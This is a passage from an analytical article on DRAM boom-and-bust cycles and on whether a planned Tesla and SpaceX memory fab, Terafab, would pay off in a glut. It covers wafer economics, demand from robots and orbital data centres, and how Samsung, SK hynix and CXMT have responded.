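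Once the glut arrives, memory makers are slow to cut output. They have already paid for the buildings and machines, so it makes sense to keep running as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. Prices can therefore fall far below the full cost of production and stay there until a maker stops adding capacity.

In the last cycle, the price large buyers paid for a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 68%, from $4.10 in the third quarter of 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023. Samsung had added capacity for 130,000 wafers a month in 2022, just as people were buying fewer phones and PCs. SK hynix went from an operating profit of 12.4 trillion won in 2021 to a loss of 7.7 trillion in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won that year. SemiAnalysis reported during the downturn that Samsung was sharply cutting its building plans. Such cuts, including the long suspension of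 Samsung's P5 factory, left the industry with too little space when AI demand rose sharply.

Revenue per wafer shows how extreme the present DRAM boom is. In 2023 DRAM makers earned about $52 billion from roughly 18 million wafers, or $2,900 a wafer. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue of $1.153 trillion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). On about 25 million wafers, that is $46,000 a wafer, or 16 times the 2023 figure. Most of the increase comes from higher prices, although each wafer also carries more bits now and more wafers carry HBM.

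Based on SK hynix's building costs, the capacity to make one DRAM wafer a month costs about $280,000. A fab running at full capacity would earn that back in about six months at the revenue forecast for 2027, before running costs, but would take eight years at 2023 revenue. The returns forecast for 2027 make it very likely that the industry will build too much.

### What a glut would do to Terafab

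The best argument for making memory in-house is that Terafab would mainly supply its owners. A company that sells memory loses money in a glut because its revenue collapses, but Terafab would have little such revenue to lose. Tesla and SpaceX would also be sure of a supply in the next shortage, which matters a lot to Tesla because it cannot ship a robot without memory.

But the owners would still bear the cost of a glut in another form, because they would be making memory that they could buy more cheaply. Terafab's memory target comes to 8.4 million wafers a year. Buying as much memory from others would cost about $390 billion at the average revenue per wafer forecast for 2027, and only $24 billion at that of 2023. Suppose the memory half of the plant costs $200 billion and lasts ten years, which adds $2,400 to the cost of each wafer, and that running it costs another $2,000. At 2023 prices:

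- **Running the plant** would save the owners $900 a wafer compared with buying, so they would keep it open.
- **Having built it** would leave them $1,500 a wafer worse off than if they had bought all their memory, or about $12.6 billion a year.

Those figures are based on Terafab getting as much saleable memory from a wafer as its competitors. If it got half as much, each wafer would replace only $1,450 of purchases but cost $2,000 to run, so the owners would save money by closing the lines.

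Tesla and SpaceX do not appear to have said whether Terafab would sell memory to other companies. They may have to consider it, since a plant this large would otherwise depend entirely on the success of their own products. Selling spare memory would be difficult, because large customers test a new supplier's chips for months and Terafab would probably have the most to sell when memory was plentiful. An AI slump would be the worst case, because it would reduce SpaceX's own need for memory and the market price at the same time. Demand from phones and PCs might not make up for it. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools off.

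Terafab would compete with other memory makers even if it supplied only its owners. If Tesla stopped buying from Micron, Micron would have to sell that memory to other customers, and the effect on the market would be much the same as if Terafab had sold its own memory to them.

### Demand after 2032

Musk expects robots and orbital data centres to need all the chips Terafab can make. It would be as hard for robots to use up Terafab's memory as its logic chips. A wafer of ordinary DRAM today holds about 2,000 gigabytes after losses. If each robot carried 128 gigabytes, which is generous, ten million robots a year would use about 53,000 wafers a month, or 8% of Terafab's memory. A hundred million robots a year would use about 530,000, or 76%. Denser DRAM would reduce the number of wafers needed.

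Data centres could use the memory much sooner. The 700,000 wafers would be enough for roughly 47 gigawatts of AI hardware a year. If 80% of it went into orbit, at Musk's figures of 100 kilowatts a ton and 200 tons a flight, SpaceX would need about five Starship launches a day to carry it. A gigawatt of AI data centre now costs around $40 billion. Even if Musk's companies could halve that, 47 gigawatts would cost $940 billion a year. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies worldwide to invest $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to a headline on 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

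The optimists have a good precedent. In 2025, TrendForce reported, OpenAI estimated that its Stargate data-centre project would need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, more than Terafab's whole memory target. That was not a firm order either, but it shows that Musk is not the only buyer thinking on this scale.

The suppliers and analysts whom Hsiao mentions are less sure. Some equipment suppliers even doubt that demand will stay strong enough for SK hynix to complete its own expansion, according to TrendForce, although SK hynix already has the customers that Terafab lacks. In July, *韓 '800조 메가 프로젝트' 가동에…대만 반도체 업계 "수급 압박" 촉각* (박, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan were watching the Korean plan for the pressure it might put on supply and prices.

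The two views differ over how fast demand will grow, and the capacity figures give a rough threshold between them. If the established makers reach 3 million wafers a month in 2033 and bits per wafer rise 10% a year, the world will make three times as much memory as in 2026, or 3.7 times as much with Terafab.

| Starting point in 2026 | Yearly demand growth that would absorb the established makers' output | With Terafab as well |
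|---|---|---|
| Supply roughly equals demand | 17% | 21% |
| Supply meets 60% of demand | 9% | 12% |

The 60% figure comes from industry estimates for 2027 that Borecraft cites, and it is probably too low because of duplicate orders. Before the AI boom, demand for DRAM bits usually grew by about 15 to 20% a year. A return to that rate would leave room for the established makers' plans and perhaps some of Terafab's. The doubters would be right if growth fell even somewhat below that rate after the backlog clears. A further shift to HBM would help Terafab because the same wafers would produce fewer bits.

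### How competitors responded

Samsung and SK hynix do not appear to have commented publicly on the November report. Their main expansion plans predate it, so the faster construction at Pyeongtaek and Yongin is not a response to Terafab's target.

On 24 November, two weeks after the report, 第一财经 reported that Goldman Sachs had sharply cut its target prices for both companies' shares. The bank was cautious about 2028, although it thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years. Terafab's target, which is for some time after 2032, probably had little to do with the cuts.

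CXMT seems to be a more immediate concern. In October it announced that it would launch server memory with a denser cell layout by the end of the year, ahead of Samsung and SK hynix. Samsung's share price swung by more than 7% the next day, according to a column in ETNews. The two Korean companies are also upgrading their Chinese factories, partly to fend off CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories*.
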